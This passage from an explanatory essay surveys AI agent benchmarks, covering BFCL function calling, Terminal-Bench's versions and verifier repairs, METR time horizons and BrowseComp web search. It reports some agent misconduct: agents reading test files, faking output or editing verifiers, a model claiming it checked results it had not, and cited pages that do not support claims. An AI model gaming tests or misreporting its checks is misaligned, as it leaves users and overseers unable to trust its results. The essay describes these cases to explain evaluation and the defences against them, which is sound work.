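Scores in the other single-call categories are further from the maximum, but they separate models less than one might expect. Granite, with 3 billion parameters, scored 87.0% on non-live calls and 76.5% on live ones. GPT-5.3-chat scored 84.1% on nearly the same tasks combined, so a leading commercial model from earlier in the year was only slightly ahead of one small enough to run on a laptop. The lenient checker doesn't account for the small gap, since GPT-5.3-chat still failed 13% of the tasks under it.

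*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports that nine commercial models scored between 68.6% and 89.5% on live simple tasks, but some did much worse on other types of task. One failed all 16 live parallel tasks, which looks more like the result of an interface that returns one call at a time than a lack of skill. Another scored 86.4% on live simple tasks but only 48.2% on live multiple tasks, which differ mainly in that the model has to choose among functions.

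Conversations and memory are far from saturated, at least for small models. Granite scored 23.0% on the conversations and 33.6% on memory.

### From a correct call to a finished task

The case for checking single calls is mostly practical. A program can grade thousands of them in little time, with no other model acting as judge, and it always gives the same verdict on the same call. *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used. (The model's output can still vary. In *PROOF-Gen* (2026), repeated runs on 240 BFCL conversations differed by up to 1.6 points.)

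Checking individual calls also shows what kind of mistake a model made, which a pass rate on finished tasks doesn't. On the parallel multiple tasks, the study of synthetic data found that a model trained on the ToolAce dataset wrote the wrong number of calls 36% of the time, compared with 5.5% for a model trained on APIGen's data. When the number was right, both models got a name or a value wrong about 11% of the time. A developer who sees this knows to add training examples with several calls.

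Exact matching does mark some valid alternatives as wrong, but the error is small on BFCL's own single calls, and a better checker can reduce it. I expect it to matter mainly when two models' scores are only a few points apart.

 

The other objection, that a correct call is weak evidence that a model can finish a task, is more serious, and BFCL's results support it. The reference solutions to the 200 base conversations contain 1,142 calls, about six per conversation. If a model gets each call right 95.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it should complete about 77% of the conversations. The small model that scored 95.5% on simple Python calls completed 21.9% of conversations across the four variants.

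The gap is too large to be explained by accumulated mistakes in writing calls. The conversations offer many more functions at once, and the model has to carry results from one call to the next and notice when it can't proceed. Small models are especially weak at noticing when they can't proceed. *PROOF-Gen* reports that, before further training, Qwen3-4B scored 11.7% and Gemma 4 E4B scored 0% on the conversations with a missing function.

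## Working in a shell

A shell, such as Bash, is a program that runs the commands typed at a command line. Working in one poses the same difficulties for a model as BFCL's conversations, often over many more calls. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes benchmarks in which each task includes a whole project and the model makes tens or hundreds of calls.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark from Stanford University and the Laude Institute, is one of the tests developers most often report for new models. Its releases since 2025 show how testers build shell tasks and what goes wrong with them.

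### How a harness connects a model to a shell

Anthropic's bash tool keeps one session open, so a change of directory carries over to later commands. A simpler design starts a new shell for every command. If an agent then runs `cd build` in one call and `make` in the next, `make` runs in the wrong directory, so the agent has to write `cd build && make` in a single call. But a frozen command doesn't block later ones in this design, whereas in a persistent session it blocks them all until the harness restarts the session.

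Terminus, the agent that the Terminal-Bench team built as a neutral way to compare models, lets a model type into a terminal as a person would. According to Terminal-Bench's first release post, the agent's only tool is a window in tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, and the model sends keystrokes to that window. The model can therefore stop a command with Ctrl-C or type into a text editor, but it can also get stuck in the editor. In one published run, Terminus with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to build the Linux kernel from source. It installed the editor nano, couldn't operate it properly, and gave up without trying another tool.

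The shell usually runs inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the damage stays in the container. Testers can also start every attempt from the same state.

Long output is a problem because the model's context is limited. Compiling a large program can print thousands of lines, so many harnesses cut out part of the output, and the line that explains an error may be in the missing part. An agent can get around this by saving the output and searching it:

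```bash
make > build.log 2>&1
grep -n -m 5 "error" build.log
```

The first command writes normal output and error messages to a file. The second prints the first five lines that contain "error", with their line numbers.

Harnesses also commonly limit how long a command can run. A web server never finishes on its own, so an agent that starts one in the foreground waits until the limit runs out. It should start the server in the background, by adding `&` to the command, and then send it a request to see whether it responds. Similarly, an agent that needs to train a machine-learning model for three hours should start the job in the background, have it write its progress to a file, and check the file now and then.

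### One tool in place of many

BFCL's simulated services need 128 functions. A bash tool has one main argument, the command, and yet it can do far more, because commands combine. Suppose a developer wants to know which errors occur most often in a folder of log files:

```bash
grep -h ERROR logs/*.log | cut -d' ' -f3- | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head
```

Each vertical bar passes the output of one program to the next. Together the programs pick out the error lines, remove the date and time, count identical messages and print the ten most frequent. Nobody wrote these programs for this question. With a fixed set of functions, a developer would have had to foresee the question and write a function for it. If no existing program fits, the agent can write one in Python and run it.

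Because a bash tool accepts any text, its schema contains little information about how to use it. The model has to know the commands from training or look them up in the manuals on the machine. The schema for `change_booking`, by contrast, lists the parameters and their types, which constrained decoding can enforce.

The feedback can also be misleading. Programs report success or failure with a number called the exit status, and by default Bash takes the status of a chain of piped programs from the last one. So `make | tail -5` can report success after a failed build, because `tail` successfully printed the last five lines. The agent has to read those lines to find out that the build failed.

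According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Terminal-Bench requires a model to know the shell and its programs, keep track of the computer's files and running processes, and plan steps that the instruction doesn't spell out. In BFCL's single-call tasks, by contrast, the prompt contains everything the model needs.

One easy task from the first release tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar tool, a custom encryption program supplied with a manual. In the published run, the agent called the program with `--help`, which prints its options, and then completed the task. The model needed details of the program and looked them up, which a pattern-completing model would have no reason to do. But this is only one run, and calling a program with `--help` is itself a very familiar habit.

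### The parts of a task

A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a verifier (the program that grades the attempt). In a task that Epoch AI quotes, the agent gets a file of graphene measurements from a Raman spectrometer, which shines a laser at a material and records how the wavelength of the scattered light shifts. The agent must fit two peaks in the spectrum, called G and 2D, and write the position, width, amplitude and offset of each to `results.json`.

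The environment is a container with the data file in it. The reference solution is a script, and a person has confirmed that it works. The verifier runs a set of tests after the agent stops. Because these tests check only the final state, the agent can use any program or method that puts the right numbers in the file.

The difficulty lies in the units. The file gives wavelengths in nanometers, while physicists usually state the positions of the peaks as wavenumbers. The conversion is

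$$\tilde{\nu} = 10^7\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_0} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\tilde{\nu}$ is the shift in cm⁻¹, $\lambda_0$ the laser's wavelength and $\lambda$ the measured one, both in nanometers. With a green laser of 532 nm, for example, the G peak, at a shift of about 1,580 cm⁻¹, appears at about 581 nm.

In the run that the Terminal-Bench team published, Terminus looked for the peaks at the usual wavenumber positions anyway. The fitting program finished without an error but returned nonsensical values, including negative amplitudes and enormous widths. The agent said it was checking whether the numbers made sense, then accepted them. This is close to pattern completion, because the agent followed the standard procedure for graphene without using the units in the file or the warning signs in the result.

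### Checking a task before release

A task that no agent solves may be hard or broken. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's senior reviewers, describes how the team tries to tell which. Whenever someone changes a task, an automatic check runs the reference solution, which must score 1, and an agent that does nothing, which must score 0. The first requirement catches tasks that fail a correct solution, and the second catches verifiers that pass an untouched environment.

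These rules still allow bad verifiers. A verifier that checked only whether `results.json` exists would satisfy both, since the reference solution creates the file and an idle agent doesn't. Reviewers therefore tell agents to cheat before approving a task. According to Bauer, an agent given the chance will read the test files, fake the output or edit the verifier. When it finds a shortcut, the task's writers often have to rewrite the verifier to check the final state rather than the method.

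When leading agents make an honest attempt and fail, reviewers read the trajectories to see whether the cause was a lack of ability, an unclear instruction or a faulty environment. An automated review also applies 35 criteria, including whether someone could work out from the instruction alone what the tests require.

Even after all this, Bauer examined the hardest tasks in the finished set and found a few that agents couldn't solve as written. In some, the verifier tested for a different result than the instruction indicated. In others, the time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution assumed. A reference solution can pass even when the instruction and verifier don't match, because its author knows what the verifier tests for, while the agent knows only the instruction.

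Terminal-Bench 3.0 added another defense by giving the verifier its own container. If the tests run in the agent's working environment, an agent with full control of the machine can tamper with them or with programs they depend on. According to the 3.0 release post, the harness now copies out the agent's output files at the end, records them, and loads them for grading into a separate container that the agent can never access. Because the files are on record, the team can also correct a verifier and regrade old attempts without paying for new ones.

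Separate containers don't stop an agent from finding an answer online. The team gives agents internet access but tells them not to look for solutions to the specific task, and says this instruction is surprisingly effective.

### Repairs and version numbers

The benchmark has changed several times in 18 months:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
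| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully selected tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | A new and much harder set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | More time and computing power, eight tasks removed |
| 4.1 | Late 2026 | 66 | Updated verifiers |

Nearly a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had faults. Terminal-Bench (2026) found that nine were affected by changes to software or data on the internet since the release. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect.

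The repairs raised most scores. The 14 pairs of models and harnesses listed in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gained 4.8 points on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code, the company's own harness. Two pairs lost less than one point each.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both versions and found that their order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order). The faulty tasks had therefore distorted the agents' scores far more than their ranking. The faulty tasks had also wasted money, since 28.8% of the tokens that agents used in failed attempts at the repaired tasks went into work that the corrected version verifies as solvable.

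By then the leading models had little left to gain. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 91.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on version 2.1. The team responded with version 3.0, whose tasks cover seven domains. Agents produce formal proofs, music scores and computer-aided design files, as well as code and databases. The best model at launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4%. The harder tasks also widened the gaps between models. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0.

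The time limits were again too tight. For version 4.0, the team first ran the tasks with far more time and computing power than they should need, a method from an earlier experiment on hardware, and then chose settings that wouldn't affect the scores. Every attempt now gets eight hours. According to Terminal-Bench's release post for 4.0, the team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were saturated, meaning that every current model solved them five times out of five. Models refused to do two others, two had public solutions, and two had problems that nobody had managed to fix.

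The jump from 3.0 to 4.0 follows a rule that the team adapted from *semantic versioning*, in which a software version number shows what kind of change was made. A new first number means that testers have to run the agents again, because the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed. A new second number means that they only have to regrade the old attempts, because a verifier has changed. A new third number, for something like a documentation fix, means that the old results still stand.

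### Separating progress from changes in the test

The best score on the benchmark rose from 34.4% in July to 64.8% in September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The test changed in between, so the difference doesn't directly measure how much models improved, but we can estimate that from models with scores on both versions. The 3.0 scores below come from the launch, and the 4.0 scores come from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Codex is OpenAI's harness.

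| Model | Harness | 3.0 (%) | 4.0 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 33.8 | 44.5 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 34.4 | 37.3 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 21.1 | 23.6 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 20.8 | 21.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 14.3 | 17.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 14.6 | 12.4 | −2.2 |

The 4.0 scores have margins of about three to four points, so most of these changes could be noise. Fable 5's gain is too large to be noise, and removing tasks can't fully explain it. Fable 5 solved the equivalent of 25 of the 74 tasks. Even if it had failed all eight tasks that the team removed, its score on the remaining 66 would be only 38%. The rest of the gain probably comes from the longer time limits and the repairs.

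On version 4.0, the best model from the July launch scores 44.5% and Opus 5.5 scores 64.8%. About 20 points of the 30-point difference come from better models, and about 10 come from changes to the test.

Comparisons within version 3.0 avoid the problem and also show fast progress. Opus 4.8, released in May, scored 21.1%. Opus 5, released two months later, scored 42.7% according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*. Over a similar period, the Chinese company Z.ai's score rose from 5.1% with GLM 5.2 to 32.4% with GLM 5.3.

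### Scores in late 2026

Version 4.1 kept the 66 tasks and updated the verifiers. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, lists an entry called Copilot Fusion in first place with 71.2%, followed by Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 65.8% each. Opus 5.5 gained only one point from the new verifiers.

The best available figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 64.1%, from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. That puts it behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 67.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2%. The order is weak evidence of which model is better, because Snorkel AI's list gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 60.9% on the same version, and that six-point difference between two runs of one model is larger than the gaps between the three models. Apart from Copilot Fusion, the leaders all score about 65%.

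They differ much more in price. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 58.2% on version 4.0, but a full run cost about $600 with Sol and $3,300 with Astra. Sonnet 5's run cost $9,600, the most on the leaderboard, and scored 12.4%.

*Terminal-Bench-Science* tests whether these skills extend to scientific research. Its 70 tasks come from scientists' own work, such as reconstructing images, calibrating sensors and proving theorems. According to the benchmark's announcement, contributors proposed 920 tasks, and fewer than one in 13 passed review. Opus 5 had the highest score in the first results, at 30.0%. Snorkel AI's later list has GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and Fable 5.1 at 40.0%.

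Some models that are close on the original benchmark are far apart on the scientific one. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra differ by less than a point on version 4.0 but by 28 points on science. GLM 5.3 came within two points of Fable 5 on version 3.0, yet scored 8.1% on science against Fable 5's 21.4%. All of these models can operate a shell, so the differences must come largely from something else, such as knowledge of the field, or from refusals, which have affected other Terminal-Bench tasks. A low score on a shell benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks skill with the shell.

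Tasks don't need expert content to be difficult. Ewington-Pitsos (2026), in *ShellBench*, built 100 everyday tasks from more than 10 million user requests and placed them in workspaces with messy files and conflicting sources of data. The best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts, only slightly more than it solved on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Part of the reason may be that ShellBench grades safety as well as correctness. But a messy folder also makes the agent find out which of several files is the right one before it does anything else. (The choice of harness made little difference there, whereas Buchanan and colleagues saw gaps of up to 30 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 that closed with more time.)

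### Time horizons

A score of 65% means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks, and it can't be compared with a score on another set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as a common scale. Skilled people do the same tasks as the models, most of them in software, and the time they need serves as the measure of difficulty. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

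$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's *50% time horizon*.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. It estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

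A 27-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people 27 hours, however long the model itself takes. The 50% rate is an average over those tasks, so the model may solve the same half every time.

The horizon for reliable work is much shorter than the 50% horizon. If the slope $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours and a 99% horizon of 16 minutes. The real slope may differ, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable.

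Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to the shortage of very long tasks and the near-saturation of the test. The tasks that METR added in November address the near-saturation, but their human times are also partly estimates.

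The more serious limitation is that the tasks have checkable answers. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. In November it also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

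Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures for real work inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios rest on estimates derived from a separate index of model ability, so they are stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements. They still suggest that someone planning to give an agent a day's work shouldn't rely on the 27-hour figure.

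### How agents fail on hard tasks

Some failures have little to do with using a shell. After the move to eight-hour limits, most of the errors that interrupted attempts in version 4.0 were refusals and answers that exceeded the maximum length. Sonnet 5 was especially prone to overlong answers. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and still sometimes ran out of time.

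Models that work in different ways can get similar scores. On version 3.0, Fable 5 wrote more text and ran fewer commands than GPT-5.6 Sol, but their scores were within a point of each other.

Aich, a researcher at Snorkel AI, analyzed the errors of Fable 5.1 and found that it performed best where the environment gave it feedback. When it failed, it had often reached a largely correct solution and then lost it in the last step. Sometimes it destroyed its own terminal session, or said it had checked the result when it hadn't. In other cases, the correct answer depended on a convention that never came up during the attempt.

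Aich regards the lost terminals and the missing checks as close to a pass, since the work was mostly done. That seems right for the lost terminals, and a harness that restores a session might prevent some of them. A check that the agent only claims to have run is more worrying, because a user who reads only the final message can't tell whether the result was tested. Terminus did something similar with the Raman data in 2025, and its answer was nonsense.

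Failures caused by using the wrong convention are harder to judge. If an experienced specialist would know which convention applies without being told, the model lacks knowledge that the job requires. But the task may have the same fault as the database task that asked for PostgreSQL and tested for Spark SQL. To find out which, a tester would have to give the instruction to a competent person and see whether that person gets it right.

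## Finding information on the web

An agent with web access can look up an unfamiliar convention in a specialist field. It usually does this with a search tool and a fetch tool, as in the example of the mayor of Tromsø. Each tool needs only one main argument, so writing a valid call is rarely difficult. The hard parts are choosing the query, judging the results and deciding when to stop.

Search result snippets are often too short to answer a question, while full pages quickly fill the model's context. Some harnesses therefore trim the pages. In a setup for searching Wikipedia, *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) keeps only the sentences of each article that are relevant to the task.

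### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of a language model doing research this way. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations in which people answered questions with a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, go back or stop. It could take at most 100 actions. Before each action, the harness cleared the context and gave the model only a written summary of the current state, including the question and the visible part of the page. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

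Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked one. Human judges preferred the chosen answer to the human demonstrators' answer 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

Human judgments of long answers are slow and noisy, and they reward persuasion. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method encouraged the model to pick references that judges would find convincing. Questions with short, known answers avoid these problems.

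### Questions built backwards

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The writer of each one starts with a fact and works backwards to the question.

Suppose a writer starts with an obscure novel called *The Salt Ledger* and reads about its author. (The book and everything about it are invented.) The question might be:

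> A former village school now houses a fishing museum. One of the school's teachers, whose mother kept a lighthouse, published a single novel in the 1930s. What is the novel's title?

Anyone who has the title can confirm it from a biography and the museum's website, but finding it takes a long search. If 60 fishing museums occupy old schools, and each school had 20 teachers over the years, there are 1,200 people to consider, and most of them have no web page.

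An agent that searches for the whole question will probably get pages about lighthouse museums. It does better to search for one distinctive clue, such as fishing museums in former schools, and fetch a few lists. It can then search for each village's name with "teacher" and "novelist", perhaps in the local language. Suppose it finds a teacher who published a novel in 1934 and whose mother kept a lighthouse, but a library catalogue lists two novels under that name. A hasty agent would drop the candidate because the question says "a single novel", but opening the second record would show that it belongs to someone else with the same name.

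Success on such a question is some evidence against pure pattern completion, since the model has to use what the tools return. But it isn't evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar tool, because search and fetch are among the most familiar tools.

A language model usually grades the agent's final answer by comparing it with the reference answer. *GLM-5* (2026) found that BrowseComp results depend on both the grading model and its prompt, and that open models can be biased graders.

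### When the pages outgrow the context

A search for the novel could easily involve reading a hundred pages. A model's accuracy may fall well before its context is full, and the GLM-5 paper reports a substantial drop beyond about 100,000 tokens. Most harnesses for long searches therefore remove material from the context as the search proceeds.

An agent can replace its history with a summary and continue from there, much as WebGPT did at every step. The restart prompt in *RECAP* (2026) attributes the summary to "another agent" and instructs the model to build on it. A summary can omit a detail that matters later, for example that the agent has already ruled out a certain village.

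A cruder method, *discard-all*, deletes every earlier tool call and result, and the agent starts again with only the question. This works surprisingly well, probably because a fresh start frees the agent from a bad line of search. If each start has an independent chance $p$ of finding the answer, and the agent always recognizes the right answer when it sees it, then its chance of success after $k$ starts is

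$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each start succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, the chance that at least one of four independent starts succeeds is 76%. Real attempts aren't independent, and agents accept wrong answers, so the gain is smaller in practice. *LoHoSearch* (2026) combined discard-all with a check that the answer meets every condition in the question, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 14 points on BrowseComp.

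The agent can also manage its own context. In *Traverse* (2026), the agent has a tool that saves notes in a fixed template and then clears everything else. The harness reports token use after every call, so the agent can decide to save its notes before it runs out of context. *LongSeeker* (2026) trained an agent to make similar decisions and found that it deleted cautiously, probably because it is hard to know early in a search what will prove irrelevant.

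Trimming or compacting the history matters less for models with very large contexts. According to LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, a page that collects published scores on that benchmark, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 90.4% with a million-token context and no trimming, and 91.2% when the harness compacted the history at 300,000 tokens.

Another approach is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own context. Anthropic tested this with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5. A single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens scored 88.0%. A team of ten scored 4.2 points more and took less than half the time. The best result, 93.3%, came from a lead agent that could start any number of sub-agents and keep working while they searched. Claude Opus 4.8 also gained 4.2 points from multiple agents, according to figures in R&D World (2026). All of these gains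 required extra tokens. The ten-agent team was typically slower than a single agent on the easier questions, because coordination took up the time that parallel searching saved.

Developers also set different limits on a search. LLM Reference lists a cap of 500 steps for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1,024 rounds for LongCat-2.5, from the Chinese company Meituan. The harness in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds a reminder to answer before the turns run out, which can lead a model to guess correctly where it would otherwise have given no answer. A BrowseComp score therefore depends on the search budget and the harness as well as the model.

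### From 50% to over 90%

The 2025 scores below come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, another collection of published results. The 2026 scores come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, except Kimi K3.1 Pro's, which LLM Reference took from Moonshot AI's launch table.

| System | Reported | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 49.7 |
| OpenAI deep research | 2025 | 51.5 |
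| GPT-5, high effort | 2025 | 54.9 |
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 68.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | June 2026 | 88.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5, with sub-agents | June 2026 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 92.1 |

BrowseComp is now close to saturated. The leading models can find most obscure facts of this kind given enough time and tokens. Their scores no longer show much about which of them searches best, because Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro are within 1.3 points of one another, while sub-agents alone added 5.3 points to Mythos 5's score.

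A good BrowseComp score may not carry over to longer searches. On LoHoSearch, whose questions require them, the best setup with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 16.8%, while LLM Reference lists 73.2% on BrowseComp for the same model at its highest effort setting. The combination that added 14 points on BrowseComp added only 6.8 on LoHoSearch. V4-Flash isn't a leading model, so its low score doesn't show how well the best models would do.

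Training on this style of question can also raise the score a lot. *Bathys* (2026) took a model with 9 billion parameters from 18.3% to 66.5%, nearly the best score of 2025. The trained model also improved on three other search tests, so it learned more than BrowseComp's format, but all of them have short answers. (Answers that have leaked onto the web are another possible reason for high scores.)

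### Separating the agent from the search engine

When an agent fails on the live web, the model may have written poor queries, or the search engine may have returned poor results to good ones. The web and search engines also change, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) addresses these problems by giving every agent the same fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

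To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the BrowseComp questions along with their answers and had it find web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages. They had to mark the passages that justified each clue and confirm that the clues together led to the answer. After this check, 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. To make the search realistic, Chen and colleagues added misleading pages, which they collected by splitting each question into about seven simpler ones and searching for those on Google. On average, a question has 6 pages with evidence and 76 misleading ones.

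The selection probably makes the benchmark somewhat easier than the original, because it leaves out the questions whose evidence was hardest to collect even for someone who knew the answer.

Chen and colleagues then paired each model with different search engines. BM25, a traditional method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts the query and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can find relevant documents that use different words. Each search returned the beginnings of five documents.

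| Model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the better search engine, added between 7 and 22 points over BM25, depending on the model, but the choice of model mattered more. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-5 scored twice as high as GPT-4.1 and almost seven times as high as Qwen3-32B, which often didn't search despite being told to. o3 scored higher with BM25 than gpt-oss-120B did with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These models are all from 2025, and the gaps would be different with today's models.

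Much of the stronger models' advantage comes from searching repeatedly with new queries. When Chen and colleagues gave the search engine BM25 the whole question as a single query, its top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 found 61.7% of them with the same engine by making about 23 searches per question, which returned at most about 116 documents in total. With a better engine than BM25, raising gpt-oss-20B's effort setting from low to high increased its searches from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%.

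Reading full documents also helped, but less. With a fetch tool, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, while Qwen3-32B rarely used the tool and gained only 1.3 points.

In another experiment, the models didn't have to search, because the prompt contained all the documents with evidence. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. Both models could therefore understand the evidence, and when they had to search, they failed mainly because they didn't find it. Finding it depends on both the model and the search engine, since a good query is only useful if the engine can match it to the right documents.

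A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues added almost 10 million more and found the same ranking of search engines, but they tested only two weak models as full agents on the larger collection. *CORE* (2026) uses a later version of the benchmark that has 553 million documents.

### What a short answer leaves out

Besides a name or a title, a person who asks for research usually needs to know whether the sources are any good, which source supports which claim, and what the agent failed to find.

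BrowseComp tests a model's judgment of sources only indirectly, when a bad page leads to a wrong answer. On a different kind of question, WebGPT relied on an unreliable page. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, which was reasonably faithful to the page it cited.

A cited page can be relevant and still not support the claim that cites it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links, then fetched the cited pages. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims that cited them. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would miss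 most of these errors.

Citations got worse when the models were allowed to search more. When the maximum number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Part of the drop could come from their counting program, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer searches lead to longer passages, more sentences fail because they are checked against a citation that wasn't meant for them. But this is unlikely to explain a fall of 62 points, and it doesn't explain why the two models differ so much.

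The methods that help agents with long searches can themselves damage citations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open research systems in which sub-agents read pages and pass notes to a lead agent. They compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received. Agents that summarized a single document made the fewest mistakes, in one system in only 0.9% of sentences. In another system, an agent that summarized all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62%. Some of these were invented facts, and others were true statements that had lost their citations. Giving the lead agent original excerpts instead of rewritten notes, and telling it not to use uncited material, raised the share of properly cited claims by 5 points. (The grader was a language model, which gave the same verdict as human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50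 sentences.)

Some benchmarks grade longer answers. DeepSearchQA requires complete lists, so an agent loses points for stopping too early and for adding wrong items. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 got 87.0% of the lists entirely right. DRACO, from the search company Perplexity, grades whole reports against experts' criteria, including the quality of citations. Mythos 5 scored 86.4%, but replacing the grading model can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, so the score means little by itself.

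BrowseComp does not reward an agent for admitting that it found nothing, because every question has an answer and a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank. In 2021, WebGPT already almost always tried to answer, even on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, whereas GPT-3 with a cautious prompt replied "I have no comment" to 49% of them.

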